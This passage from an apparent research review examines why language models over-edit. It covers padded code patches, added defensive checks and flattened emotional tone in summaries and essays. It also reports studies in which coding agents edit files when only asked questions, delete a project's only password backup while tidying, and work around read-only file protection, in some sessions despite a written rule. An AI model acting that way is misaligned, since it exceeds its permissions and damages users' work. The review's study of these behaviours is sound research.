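The fluency prior could explain the extra checks only if they were common in the code that models learn from. Human patches suggest they are not, at least in established projects. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches with human ones for the same issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. The comparison included only patches that resolved the issue, and ignored tests, new files and documentation. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human patch. Newer models tended to write longer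 patches, and the average excess length had little relation to how many issues a model resolved.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged why the longer patches were longer. They classified about 60% as using more code than necessary for the same fix, 50 to 65% as going beyond the issue, and 20 to 30% as overly defensive. The judges' instructions described the human patch as minimal and optimal, which may have biased them toward labeling anything else unnecessary. The maintainers of a popular library may also write leaner code than the tutorials and hobby projects that models are trained on, so this comparison can't rule out the fluency prior.

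Comparing base and tuned models is more informative. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares them in two families of coding models. In some tests, the model saw the code before and after a gap and had to write the missing part. In others, it had to complete a function from a description. The researchers classified samples of failed answers by hand, and the table shows the share with extra or redundant code.

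| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, filling gaps | 10% | 48% | 42% | 94% |
| ClassEval, filling gaps | 2% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| SAFIM, filling gaps | 22% | 22% | 10% | 58% |
| ClassEval, completing functions | 6% | 48% | 34% | 98% |
| BigCodeBench, completing functions | 0% | 6% | 16% | 22% |

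These are shares of failures, so they could rise because other kinds of failure became rarer. But an automatic count of all the gap-filling answers also shows a large increase for DeepSeek-Coder. About 1% of the base models' answers contained a function or class definition, compared with 13 to 17% of the tuned models' answers.

This counts against the idea that pretraining alone produces the additions. However, the gap-filling format favors base models because it uses special markers learned in pretraining. A tuned model that has partly lost the format may write too much because it fails to stop at the end of the gap, rather than because it favors fuller answers.

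The effect of fine-tuning also varies. On the HumanEval test, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had an accuracy of 71.0% before tuning and 61.9% in the official tuned version. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on about 185,000 examples from two public datasets, its accuracy was 70.1%. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of surplus code, but the result suggests that the drop in the official version came from something specific to Qwen's own examples or later training.

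Some additions look like attempts to be safe. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a message decoder that needed one new check that enough data remained before it read a status code. The model added six checks across four read operations. Three were unnecessary, and another introduced a bug that made the program read part of a timestamp as the status code when a message was incomplete. The tests still passed because none covered incomplete messages. A rater skimming the patch would probably think it was careful.

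In another case, the cause of the addition is visible. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a system in which two language models, a reviewer and a critic, discuss the main agent's work. The task was to add one argument to a function for writing tables. Without the discussion, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that worked. With it, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the agent wrote a new method for that case. The agent also removed an existing class variable, which the task didn't require, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. A general pull toward common code doesn't explain the new method very well, because the method came from a hypothetical problem raised in the discussion.

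### Whether the same models overreach everywhere

If over-editing is part of a general habit of adding, a model that over-edits should also do more than it was asked to in other tasks. One way to check is to look at coding agents, because they can act on a user's files as well as write answers.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with another model playing the user. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why something was slow. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail, and whether repeating a step would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. These rates include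 changes to comments and notes, which the annotator in a small manual check didn't count. A person would count only an estimated 55% of the flagged cases.

The ranking changed in another scenario, where the agent needed to edit a read-only file. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94% of sessions, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the most restrained when asked questions, did so most often. A written rule against this stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Scores for general overeagerness depended more on the scenario than on the model.

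Going beyond a request can also mean deleting things. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks such as tidying a folder. In one example, three of four agent products deleted the only backup of a project's passwords along with the junk. Removing the part of the prompt that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised the share of Claude Code runs with unauthorized actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software that ran it, and was lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

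The best evidence on editing itself comes from two Claude models that appear in separate studies of code and grammar. Claude Opus 4.6 over-edited relatively little in both. Its average excess in code was 0.079 without reasoning, one of the lowest in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. With Karpo and Chernodub's basic prompt, it made a third fewer surplus grammar edits than Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also over-edited fairly little in code, but it made almost as many surplus grammar edits as Qwen3-8B.

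The essay experiments used the smaller Claude Haiku, which reversed a student's premise when asked to fix grammar. The model versions and measures differ too much to rank the models, but a model's restraint in one task seems to predict its restraint in another only weakly. This is easier to explain if models have different defaults for different kinds of work than if each has one general tendency to do more than asked.

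### Adding or replacing

A habit of adding also doesn't explain what models leave out. Wang and colleagues had their two judges compare the behavior of working patches. About 20% of the patches lacked something that the human patch provided, while just over 10% contained unrelated changes. *RealBench* (2026) reports that in whole repositories, models also wrote needless modules and omitted required ones.

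An experiment with mathematical solutions comes close to testing the two descriptions against each other. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct revise human-written solutions and its own solutions to the same 50 problems, so that they showed more of the thinking behind them. For the human solutions, they told the model to keep the original text and only insert material such as checks and reflections. The table shows average lengths in tokens.

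| Author of the solutions | Before editing | Prompt with instructions only | Prompt with instructions and 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,171 | 2,591 | 1,367 |
| The same model | 1,214 | 1,384 | 1,345 |

With examples in the prompt, the long solutions shrank and the short ones grew to almost the same average length. The examples averaged more than 3,400 tokens, so they can't have set this length. With instructions only, the human solutions stayed much longer than the others, so the model didn't always bring solutions to the same length. Du and colleagues attribute the shortening to the removal of repetition. This may have improved the text, but the model was supposed to leave the repetition in. A habit of adding can't explain why the text got shorter when the model was asked to insert material.

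Changes in emotional tone also go in both directions. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained two small models to summarize news and Reddit posts, then measured how much the summaries varied in sentiment. The variance was generally 30 to 40% lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and 25 to 30% lower after DPO. Three human annotators also found the RLHF summaries more neutral.

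They mainly attribute the decline in emotion to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version, but this explanation is less convincing than their result. The fine-tuned version was the more emotional one, so a stronger penalty should have preserved emotion. Instead, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the variance from 0.184 to 0.073. Something else must have caused the decline, or the measurements are unreliable.

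Commercial products show a similar effect, though. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that three AI browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. The need to shorten articles doesn't by itself explain this difference.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that when language models revised student essays, they roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language and often removed anecdotes and colloquial phrases. One student had compared self-driving cars to something from *Back to the Future*. Even when asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced this personal detail with a general phrase about futuristic fiction.

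News summaries are usually neutral and opinion essays usually show some emotion, so the models may have moved each text toward what they normally write in that genre. A tendency to replace the source with their default therefore fits the evidence better than a general habit of adding. It can explain why short functions grow, long solutions shrink and emotional language changes in opposite directions. The main exception is moderate over-editing in code, where a model often keeps most of the function and adds a check.

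The idea of a default can also explain almost any change after the fact. To test it, researchers could have a model write the same function or essay from scratch several times, then check whether its edits move the source toward those versions. An especially useful test would be to have the model fix a bug in a function that has more safety checks than it normally writes. Removing the extra checks would favor the default as an explanation, while adding more would favor a habit of adding.
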